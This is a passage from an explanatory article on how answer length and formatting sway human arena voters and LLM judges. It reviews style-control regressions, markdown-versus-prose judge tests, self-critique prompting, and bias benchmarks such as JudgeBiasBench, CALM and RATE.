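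Answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. With all the style corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Correcting for markdown alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale AI had found that o3 often returned plain text through the API, so some of its disadvantage may have come from how the application received its answers. But with all the corrections, o3 stayed ninth.

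The coefficients differ between groups of voters. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the Arena's own as "fairly stable" between April and July 2025. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues used the same four features to compare small models that AI agents had trained. They collected votes from visitors to an AI conference and people online in two rounds, which yielded 795 and 1,096 usable votes.

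| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | *RSI Arena*, first round | *RSI Arena*, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

With so few votes, much of this variation could be chance. The first-round coefficient for length, for example, has a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.37. The stronger link with lists is less likely to be chance, because both intervals for lists lie above the Arena's value. The voters, questions and models all differed from the Arena's, so it isn't clear which of these made lists matter more.

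Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) also found a different pattern in *What Wins a Vote?*, a much larger study of about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government arena. In a regression with five formatting features, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into a 54% chance. When they also controlled for length, vocabulary and readability, the figure fell to 11%, compared with 8% for length, and lists no longer had a statistically significant effect. These coefficients aren't directly comparable with the Arena's, because the study used the raw difference between the two answers, while the Arena divides that difference by their sum.

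Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the formatting regression, it was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question and 7% higher odds when they voted after several. Readers may rely less on layout once they have seen more of a model's answers, but the difference could have another cause, since people choose which conversations to continue.

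### Is style part of quality?

Those who defend style as part of quality point out that a reader has to find and understand the answer. A heading can show where the instructions start, and bold type can make a warning hard to miss. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 103 studies in which such cues helped people remember and apply what they had learned. The studies tested teaching materials, so they don't show how much formatting a chatbot's answer needs. If people prefer an answer that is easier to read, a leaderboard of human preference should arguably give it credit.

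Critics reply that voters reward answers that look competent. Surge AI, a company that promotes a rival to the Arena, says that length, bold headings and emojis win votes even when the answer is made up. It checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, but that doesn't show that style was the cause, and some of the disagreements could be cases where only the voter or only the reviewer called a tie. Wu and Aji's experiment is better evidence for the critics, because their crowd workers rated answers with planted errors about as highly as answers with bad grammar.

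The experimental Llama 4 Maverick also supports the critics' view. The blogger Goedecke describes how it reached second place on the Arena in 2025 with very long answers full of emojis. The Arena's operators then said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference. A developer can evidently improve its rank by training a model to please voters. But Meta's customization may have changed more than style, so the high rank doesn't show how many of the votes were mistaken.

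Part of the disagreement is about what counts as style. Goedecke considers making an answer longer by including more facts a stylistic choice. Under the definition used here, extra facts are substance, so a judge that rewards them may be right.

LMSYS calls style a confounder but admits that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. Strictly, a confounder must affect both the model's ability and the vote, but bold type doesn't make a model more able. The model produces the formatting, which may then affect the vote, so the right correction depends on how formatting influences voters.

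Take the earlier example, in which model A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and writes longer answers:

| How length wins votes | What to correct | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| It impresses voters without helping them | All of the length effect | 54% |
| Half of the effect comes from useful detail | The other half | 57% |
| Voters want longer answers for their own sake | Nothing | 60% |

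Someone has to decide how much of the length effect is legitimate, because the regression gives the same coefficient from the same votes in all three cases.

Correcting for loading time can go too far. Scale AI found that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and suggests that a wait may make an answer seem more carefully considered. But models that reason before they reply are also slower, and reasoning can improve their answers, as it did on difficult prompts in Scale's data. Correcting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. If the extra time made some of its answers better, the correction also removed credit that the model should have received for them.

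Length can contribute to quality in the same way. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, a model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained gave answers with a median length of 61 tokens and scored 207 points below the reference model, even with style control. After three more days of training, during which the agent could use the human votes, the median rose to 508 tokens and the gap shrank to 35 points. If style control had removed every effect of length, little of this gain should have remained, unless the model had also improved in other ways. Many of the first answers were probably too short to be useful.

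Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings, before and after correcting for formatting, with seven benchmarks that don't use human votes. The correction slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, from 0.72 to 0.70 for the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If formatting mostly hid weak answers, the correlations should have risen. None of the differences was statistically significant, and each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models, so the result doesn't show that style control makes rankings worse. But it also doesn't support the idea that the corrected score is a better measure of ability.

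Chatbot Arena's style control estimates how people would vote if two answers had the same length and formatting, but it doesn't make voters check facts. If both answers are three tidy paragraphs and one contains an error that the reader misses, the error doesn't lower the model's rating.

How good LLM judges appear also depends on which ranking they are compared with. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, with Arena voters and found that all seven responded to length differently from the voters. Training a judge to match the raw votes would teach it the voters' preference for length, whether or not that preference is justified. Training it to match the style-controlled ranking would teach it less of that preference, but could also make it undervalue useful detail.

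Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the rankings with and without style control side by side, so readers can see how much a model's position depends on the correction. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues propose measuring how much of such a shift is bias by randomly changing the formatting of answers while keeping the content fixed. LMSYS announced plans for randomized trials of length and markdown when it introduced style control in 2024.

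## The same answer with and without markdown

In 2025 Soumik tested how LLM judges respond when an answer's formatting changes but its content stays fixed, much as Zilinskas and colleagues propose testing human voters. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, ten each from maths, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and creative writing, and wrote every answer in both markdown and plain prose. Five LLM judges compared the two versions and could pick either one or declare a tie. A tie was the right verdict, since the content was meant to be the same.

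The markdown version originally always came first in the prompt, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have seemed to favour markdown. Soumik later added a copy of every pair with the order reversed, which makes 100 comparisons per judge, and averaged the results over both orders.

### Reading the bias score

Soumik summarizes the verdicts in a signed score,

b = P(judge prefers markdown) − P(judge prefers prose).

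The score runs from −1, when the judge always picks prose, to +1, when it always picks markdown. A similar score for length is the judge's preference for the longer answer minus its preference for the shorter one.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
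| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

All five are well behind today's best models.

A score of +0.76 means that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown on between 76% and 88% of the pairs, depending on how many ties it declared. If t is the share of ties and b is the score, markdown's share is (1 − t + b) / 2. If there were no ties, it chose markdown on 88% of the pairs and prose on 12%. If it never chose prose, it chose markdown on 76% and declared a tie on the other 24%.

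Scores near zero are more ambiguous. A judge scores 0 if it always declares a tie, but also if it picks markdown half the time and prose the other half. GPT-4o was closer to the second case. On the 30 pairs that Soumik breaks down fully, it chose markdown 53% of the time and prose 40%, so it correctly declared a tie on only about 7% of them. Its score was low because its preferences mostly cancelled out, and the scores by topic show where.

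| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual knowledge | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Instruction following | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

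Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version of every maths answer, whichever version came first. For creative writing, most of the preference disappeared. Soumik suggests that headers, lists and code blocks are more useful in a technical answer than in a story, so the judges may be responding partly to a real gain in readability.

Each topic has only ten questions, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The overall scores have a margin of error of about 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.76) and almost 0.3 for GPT-4o (+0.10), based on a rough calculation that treats each question as one observation. Gemini's score is therefore clearly above zero, but GPT-4o's isn't.

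### Order and length

Soumik also measured position bias and found it negligible, at 0.04 or less for every judge. But the test showed judges two identical answers, so they could declare a tie. They may still be swayed by order when the answers differ.

Soumik's other results suggest that this happened. The judges also gave verdicts in both orders on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, with disagreements between the two counted as ties. Ties rose from 14 to 83 for GPT-4o and from 12 to 54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on which of the five judges was used, about 8% to 17% of the comparisons had a winner in one order that didn't win in the other, though chance explains some of these. Lukassen and colleagues also swapped the order of different answers. After accounting for chance, this changed at least 21% of verdicts from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and at most 6% from their 2026 LLM judges.

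The length scores come from another 50 pairs, for which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer (64 words on average) and an expanded one (178 words). Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the longer answer, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was neutral.

A judge that prefers short answers might be penalizing filler or length itself. To test which, Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each off at the end of a sentence, keeping about 40% of its length, so the full version was more complete. All five judges preferred the full version in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude's slight preference for brevity therefore didn't stop it from recognizing a complete answer.

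The control is much less informative about the judges that prefer longer answers, because a judge that always picked the longer text would get a perfect score on the cut answers. It therefore doesn't rule out length alone as the reason for their preferences on the expanded pairs, as Soumik takes it to. Llama and the Gemini models may be rewarding padding, or the extra hundred words may add something useful.

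### The two readers

If people also prefer the markdown versions, the judges may only be reflecting what readers find helpful. Soumik therefore had two annotators choose between the versions on 30 of the pairs. The annotators picked markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o picked it 73% to 97% of the time.

Soumik excluded the results of one annotator, who picked the first answer all 30 times. The two remaining annotators were Soumik, who knew what the experiment was testing, and a volunteer. They chose the version they would rather read and use. They saw the markdown rendered as headings and bold type, whereas a language model receives the raw asterisks and hash signs.

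The percentages are also hard to compare. Suppose 57 out of 100 readers prefer the markdown version of every answer. A judge that always sides with the majority would choose markdown 100% of the time, even if its preference were no stronger than the readers'. To rule this out, Soumik would need many readers per pair to establish which version the majority preferred. With only two, the best evidence is that they agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as two coin flips would. That suggests that readers had no consistent preference, in which case the judges should have declared far more ties.

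The 30 pairs may also exaggerate the gap. All the judges but Claude leaned further towards markdown on these pairs than on the full set. Llama, for example, scored about +0.70 on the pairs and +0.40 on the full set.

### Can the pairs be trusted?

The test depends on Gemini 2.5 Flash having kept the content the same. If it tended to add a step or an example when it wrote in markdown, some of the judges' preference for markdown was justified. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the judges, and the two Gemini models have the highest scores. They may favor the way a Gemini model formats its answers.

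Synthetic pairs can have flaws that are hard to notice. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, had language models write false answers in Turkish and tested whether judges preferred the true ones. A wrong setting cut off most of the false answers after about two words, and one judge, GLM-5.2, picked the true answer only 64% of the time, compared with 96% in English. The gap persisted when Ballı increased the sample from 50 items to 500, and the small amount of Turkish in the model's training data seemed a plausible explanation. Ballı discovered the error only by reading the false answers. With the setting fixed, GLM-5.2 made no mistakes on a set of 80.

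Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each condition before calculating anything. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance of finding at least one fault among n items is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 30% of items are faulty, a random sample of 13 is enough to give a 99% chance of including at least one faulty item. But checking a sample works best for obvious faults, and a missing "because" in a bulleted answer would be much easier to overlook.

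Ballı also ran a markdown test in which the two versions differed only by a bullet in front of the answer, so their content was the same.

| Judge | Chose the bulleted version, answers of 1–2 words | Chose the bulleted version, answers of 16 or more words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% (English), 43% (Turkish) | 81% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% (English), 89% (Turkish) | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% (English), 2% (Turkish) | 0% |

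DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from preferring plain text to preferring the bullet as the answers got longer, so one score per judge can be misleading. However, the long answers were all in Turkish and came from a different model than the short Turkish ones. The two versions also always appeared in the same order, so some of these preferences may be for a position. Still, newer judges don't necessarily have the same preferences as older ones. In the table, Gemini 3.5 Flash rejected the bullet almost every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had strongly preferred markdown in Soumik's test. A single bullet in front of two words is a poor use of markdown, though, and a judge could reasonably dislike it.

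Parts of Soumik's paper still describe old results, from before Soumik revised the experiments in response to reviewers' comments. The conclusion gives style bias as 0.76 to 0.92 and says that all the judges prefer concise answers. That claim comes from the old length scores, which were negative for all five judges, from −0.20 for Llama to −0.76 for Claude. But in 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. When Soumik rescored each verdict by which answer was longer, three of the judges preferred longer answers.

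The other leftover inconsistencies matter less. The paper gives the size of the dataset as both 225 and 375 pairs, and says that style bias is far larger than verbosity bias for every judge, although Llama's scores for the two are +0.40 and +0.44. But the revised style scores are consistent with each other, since each judge's five topic scores average exactly to its overall score.

### Remedies that raise agreement

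Soumik tested several ways to make the judges more reliable.

| Remedy | What the judge does | Calls per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Order swap | Judges both orders, and a disagreement becomes a tie | 2 |
| Rubric | Scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then gives a verdict | 1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Analyses the answers before giving a verdict | 1 |
| Repeated votes | Judges three times with different amounts of randomness, and the majority wins | 3 |
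| Combination | Uses the rubric and step-by-step reasoning in both orders | 2 |

Soumik measured success mainly by agreement with human verdicts on the 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. The combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71.0%. Both gains remained statistically significant after Soumik corrected for making 20 statistical comparisons. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points, which remained significant after the correction under one statistical test but not another. The gains for Llama were smaller, and those for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance.

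Soumik's main claim is that Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combination outperforms stronger judges at about a tenth of a cent per verdict. Claude with the same prompt costs about 15 times as much. But their scores, 71.0% and 69.5%, differ by only six comparisons out of 400, so the two are about equally good.

The paper's table of recommendations also still uses old figures. It recommends order swapping for Gemini 2.5 Pro based on a gain of 4.6 points, which shrank to 0.8 in the revised results.

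Higher agreement with the human verdicts doesn't necessarily mean less style bias. Those verdicts include 97 ties, and a judge agrees with one of these only if it also declares a tie. With the basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash declared 17 ties, so it must have been wrong on at least 80 of the 97. With the combination, it declared 65. Some of its improvement may therefore come from declaring ties more often, regardless of the answers' style. Claude's improvement had a different source, because its ties fell from 98 to 50.

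### Remedies that reduce the preference for markdown

Soumik's results for the markdown pairs are less encouraging. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's style score from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. The combination produced the largest gain in agreement, 11.5 points, but Claude's style score with it was +0.73. That is too close to +0.68 to say that the bias grew, but it didn't shrink. A developer who saw only the gain in agreement might wrongly assume that the combination had removed Claude's biases.

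Even the +0.49 is still a large bias. Without ties, it would mean choosing markdown about three times as often as prose.

The same prompts also tended to increase the preference for longer answers.

| Judge | Length score, basic prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
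| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

With only 50 pairs, most of these changes could be noise, but GPT-4o's rise of about 0.3 is harder to explain that way. Perhaps analysing both answers leads a judge to list more points in favour of the longer one. The combination's rubric also rewards completeness and depth of reasoning, which a longer answer can more easily appear to have.

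Swapping the order of the answers can't remove a preference for markdown. In the simple model from the answer-order experiments, averaging the two orders cancels the position bonus, b, and leaves answer x with its real lead, d. If x also gets a bonus m for its formatting, its leads in the two orders are d + m + b and d + m − b, which average to d + m. The markdown bonus remains because x keeps its formatting in both positions.

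The equivalent remedy for formatting is to give both answers the same format before judging. Soumik recommends this for technical questions but did not test it. It would remove the cue, but the judge would no longer see the answer as the user sees it, and a program that strips out a table's formatting might also lose information.

### Asking more than once, or asking more judges

Repeated voting has a similar limitation. It can correct a judge's error in one run out of three, but a judge that reliably favors markdown will favor it in all three. Soumik's paper reports no results for repeated voting, but two other studies measured how often votes are wrong at the same time.

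*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine judges on a classification task. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts k votes with correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For the panel, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item.

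Repeated votes from a single model are even more correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. At a correlation of 0.95, three votes are worth 1.03 independent ones, so a developer pays three times as much for almost no extra information. Votes from MiniMax judges were less correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71.

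Neither study tested markdown, but Soumik's human check allows a rough estimate for a mixed panel. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose prose or a tie on at most 1 of the 30 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash on at most 3, and Claude Sonnet 4 on at most 5. That is at most 9 pairs in total, so all three judges chose markdown on at least 21 of the same pairs. Three votes are a majority of five, so a panel of Soumik's five judges would have chosen markdown on at least 70% of the pairs, however Llama and GPT-4o voted.

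### Telling judges about their biases

A simpler approach is to tell the judge which bias to watch for. *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, the October 2026 study that pairs well-formatted wrong maths solutions with plain correct ones, tests two versions of this. The first adds a warning to the prompt that includes the line "A beautifully formatted wrong answer is still wrong." In the second, which the study calls self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, writes a critique of whether a particular bias influenced that verdict, and decides again.

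One example asks how many fruits George has if he has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The correct solution is in plain text and adds 290 pears to the 200 bananas to get 490. The wrong solution uses 45% of 200 as the number of pears, which gives 90 pears and 290 fruits, but it has a header for each step, typeset equations and a box around the final answer. Llama 3.3-70B added the formatting, with instructions not to fix any errors.

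Each judge evaluated 500 such pairs. The table shows the share of pairs for which it chose the correct solution. The external critic is a smaller model that other researchers had trained to detect four biases, none of which was formatting.

| Judge | Standard prompt | With a warning | After its own critique | After an external critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
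| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 88.6% |

The warning lowered the accuracy of all three judges by two to four pairs out of 500. The judges' own critiques raised accuracy by 4 pairs for Claude Opus 4.6, 10 for gpt-oss-120b and 22 for Gemma 4, the only judge with much room to improve.

The warning worked much better against fake citations. When wrong answers cited invented research, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78.8% of the time with the standard prompt, 90.6% with a warning and 84.4% after critiquing its own verdict. Of the 106 verdicts it had first got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the critique only 28. In its critiques, the model often recognized that a citation was fake but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer fitted the question. It could apparently justify a choice it had already made, whereas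 the warning came before it chose.

Self-critique improved 20 of the 21 results across seven biases and three judges. Telling Claude Opus 4.6 that the first verdict came from another model changed its accuracy by less than one point, so the judges weren't simply being lenient toward their own verdicts.

It is less clear that self-critique reduced formatting bias. No judge saw the same wrong solutions in plain text, so some of the original mistakes may have been failures to follow the maths. The critique also required step-by-step reasoning, while the standard prompt told judges not to explain their choice, so the reasoning may have helped them notice an arithmetic error. When the critique prompt mentioned "any systematic bias" without naming formatting, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy was 97.4%, slightly lower than with the standard prompt. Naming the bias may therefore have mattered, but Claude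 judged only five more pairs correctly when the critique named it.

The correct solution was also always the plain one. A judge that started to penalize headers and boxed answers would do better on this test, even though it had only replaced one style bias with another. Checking whether this happened to Gemma 4 would require pairs in which the well-formatted solution is correct.

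## Rewriting answers so that style and quality conflict

JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in March 2026, uses a method called counterfactual rewriting. It takes pairs of answers that people have already ranked, rewrites them so that the worse answer has the attractive feature, and counts how many correct verdicts become wrong. The self-critique experiment lacked this comparison of verdicts before and after the wrong answer is formatted. Each pair also has a correct winner, whereas Soumik's markdown and prose versions should have tied.

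### How JudgeBiasBench works

The benchmark covers twelve biases. For each one, Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection of human preferences. They built the beauty test in two steps:

- Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers. It added attractive formatting to the worse answer and removed formatting from the better one, with instructions to change as little else as possible.
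- Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the rewritten answers. Zhou and colleagues discarded a pair if Gemini no longer preferred the answer that people had preferred, which left 304 pairs.

For the question about the Moon landing, the correct answer, 1969, would be in plain prose, and the wrong answer, 1968, would have the bold labels and emojis.

The benchmark's measure is the bias sensitivity rate (BSR):

BSR = pairs judged correctly before the rewrite but wrongly after it ÷ pairs judged correctly before the rewrite.

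If a judge is right on 80 of 100 original pairs and then gets 16 of those 80 wrong, its BSR is 16 / 80 = 20%. The 20 pairs that it got wrong from the start don't count.

| Judge | Type | Correct on original pairs | BSR for beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Prompted LLM | 86.2% | 12.2% |
| o4-mini | Prompted LLM | 86.5% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted LLM | 85.9% | 17.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted LLM | 87.8% | 22.1% |
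| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prompted LLM | 62.8% | 41.1% |
| Selene-1-Mini 8B | LLM trained to judge | 78.3% | 47.9% |
| Auto-J 13B | LLM trained to judge | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 82.2% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | Reward model | 82.2% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Reward model | 82.2% | 40.4% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 79.3% | 50.2% |

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't describe today's best judges.

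Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 267 of the 304 original pairs, but got 59 of those wrong after the answers were rewritten. It did worst on beauty among the twelve biases. Six of the seven reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested were also more vulnerable to beauty, as measured by BSR, than to length, tone, citations or any other feature of the writing.

Accuracy on the original pairs is a poor guide to this weakness. Three of the reward models in the table have the same accuracy, 82.2%, but one has twice the BSR of another. A developer who compared them only on the original pairs would have no reason to prefer the Skywork model.

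Because Gemini rewrote both answers, a high BSR doesn't show whether the judge rewarded the worse answer for its new formatting or marked down the better answer for losing its own. Some of that marking down could be fair, since a long set of instructions is harder to follow without headings.

The BSR also counts only changes from right to wrong, some of which would have happened by chance. Over all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 of 4,504 test cases and from wrong to right on 291. Its BSR was 10.2%, but its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, a difference too large to be explained by chance, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%.

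### Training judges on biased wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues then tried to remove the bias through training. They had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers that looked plausible and had an attractive feature, such as rich formatting or a confident tone. They trained the LLM judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choosing the correct answer, and trained the reward models to score the correct answer above all the wrong ones.

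| Judge | Training data | Correct on original pairs | Correct on rewritten pairs | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, LLM judge | None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LLM judge | Ordinary pairs | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LLM judge | Biased wrong answers added | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary pairs | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Biased wrong answers added | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
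| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Ordinary pairs | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Biased wrong answers added | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

These figures pool all the biases, so the improvement for beauty alone may be larger or smaller. Zhou and colleagues also changed the two reward models' training method when they added the biased answers, but this explains little of the change in results. With the method held fixed, the new data lowered the Qwen reward model's BSR from 30.4% to 12.2%. But when they trained the LLM judge on one biased pair for every ordinary pair, instead of one for every four, its BSR rose slightly, to 11.9%, and its agreement with human preferences on another benchmark, RMB, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

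Suspiciously, all three trained judges were more accurate on the rewritten pairs, where the worse answer had the attractive feature, than on the original pairs. They may have learned that confident, well-formatted answers tend to be wrong, which was true of the answers GPT-4o had added to their training data. The test can't detect this new bias, because it also puts the attractive feature on the worse answer. Discarding doubtful pairs may have made the rewritten pairs easier, but the untrained judge scored ten points lower on them than on the originals.

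### CALM and the judges of 2026

JudgeBiasBench's best-known predecessor is CALM, a set of automated tests that *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used on six LLM judges. CALM covers twelve biases, including padding, emotional tone and fake citations, but not formatting. A language model or a fixed template adds the cue to an answer or to the judge's prompt. The main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the cue is added. A judge that picks the wrong answer both times therefore counts as robust, whereas the BSR excludes that pair.

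In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's tests on newer judges. On questions with known answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the better answer 97% of the time before the changes in tone and length and 84% after. GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 94% to 77%, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o fell from 99% to 87%. The newer judges were therefore no more robust on these questions, although they were much less sensitive to the order of the answers.

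Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. In the citation test, a typical model was right on 66% of the original pairs. Accuracy rose to 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation and fell to 41% when the better answer had one.

These models penalized citations, just as the 2026 LLM judges penalized padding. In CALM's examples, only the worse answer has a citation, and JudgeBiasBench does the same with formatting. A judge that penalizes bold type could therefore get an excellent BSR for beauty bias.

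The penalty for citations may not be a fault. The citations were invented, and some were implausible, so a judge could reasonably distrust an answer that contained one. Lukassen and colleagues say a test with real citations is needed to find out.

### Does a rewrite change only one thing?

Counterfactual rewriting measures style bias only if the better answer remains better after the rewrite. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a beauty rewrite that failed this condition. A user had written "I want to argue with you", and people preferred a reply that offered a civil debate and asked for a topic. The rewrite turned the other reply into a set of debate guidelines with a heading and several useful steps. This made it the better answer, so an automatic check removed the pair.

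To see how many such failures remained in the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues had two PhD students examine 100 of its rewritten pairs. The students judged that the originally better answer was still better in 97 of them. The rate was lowest for beauty, at 14 of 16 pairs. The students could see which answer people had originally preferred, which may have made them more likely to agree with that preference.

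Two reversed pairs out of 16 is a rate of 12.5%. If the rewrite reversed the true order in that share of all pairs, a perfect judge would change its verdict on those pairs and get a BSR of about 12.5%. Kimi-K2's 12.2%, among the lowest scores in the table, might then reflect no beauty bias at all, while reversals could explain only about a fifth of Auto-J's 61.9%. But 16 pairs is a very small sample, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 38%.

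Gemini 2.5 Pro's check of the benchmark may also have removed good test cases. It dropped 196 of the 500 beauty pairs. Some may have failed because the rewrite improved the worse answer, because the original human preference was doubtful, or because the formatting biased Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last is plausible because Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for markdown in Soumik's test. If this happened often, the benchmark lacks the pairs most likely to mislead judges with similar biases, and its BSRs are too low.

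CALM's rewrites have a different problem, which is that changing an answer's tone can also make it less clear. In CALM's set of factual questions, both answers reach the correct result, and the worse one differs only in being less clear and coherent. Both answers to a question about the price of a pen arrive at $1, for example, but the worse one explains it with "boom, you got the mag price". If an angry rewrite makes the better answer less clear, that answer loses its only advantage, and a judge may be right to change its verdict.

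Lukassen and colleagues found that differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in whether LLM judges changed their verdicts after a rewrite changed an answer's tone. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, and others changed almost none. Either some questions are hard for every judge, or some of the rewrites changed more than the tone. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only human judgments of the same answers could show which explanation is right.

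Errors can also enter when researchers assemble the data. Lukassen and colleagues found that most of the citations in CALM's published file seemed to belong to other answers, so they generated new citations. The file also always listed the better answer first, so a judge that tended to pick the first answer would look accurate.

### Comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a way to remove some of these side effects without having to find them. They rewrite the answer twice and compare the two rewrites with each other, not with the original. They developed the method for reward models, but it can work with any judge that scores each answer separately.

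Suppose the original is an answer about the Moon landing, written in plain prose with two spelling mistakes. A language model asked to add markdown also corrects the spelling. It is then asked to turn the result back into plain prose. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Layout | Spelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Plain | Two mistakes | 6.0 |
| First rewrite | Markdown | Correct | 7.5 |
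| Second rewrite | Plain | Correct | 7.1 |

The first rewrite scores 1.5 points higher than the original, but 1.1 of those points come from corrected spelling, which the second rewrite keeps when it removes the markdown. The estimated effect of markdown is therefore the difference between the two rewrites, 7.5 − 7.1 = 0.4. If the original had been in markdown, the first rewrite would remove it and the second would restore it, and the comparison would still be between the two rewrites.

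More generally, let m be the effect of markdown on the score, e₁ the side effects present in the first rewrite and e₂ those present in the second. The comparison gives

(original score + m + e₁) − (original score + e₂) = m + e₁ − e₂.

The side effects cancel if e₁ and e₂ are equal. That is plausible for corrected spelling or a model's habitual choice of words, because both rewrites will have them. It is less plausible for changes that come with only one of the layouts. If the model adds a summary whenever it writes in markdown and deletes it when it returns to prose, the estimated effect of markdown includes the summary's value. The method would also have failed on the debate guidelines if the model had removed the extra advice along with the headings.

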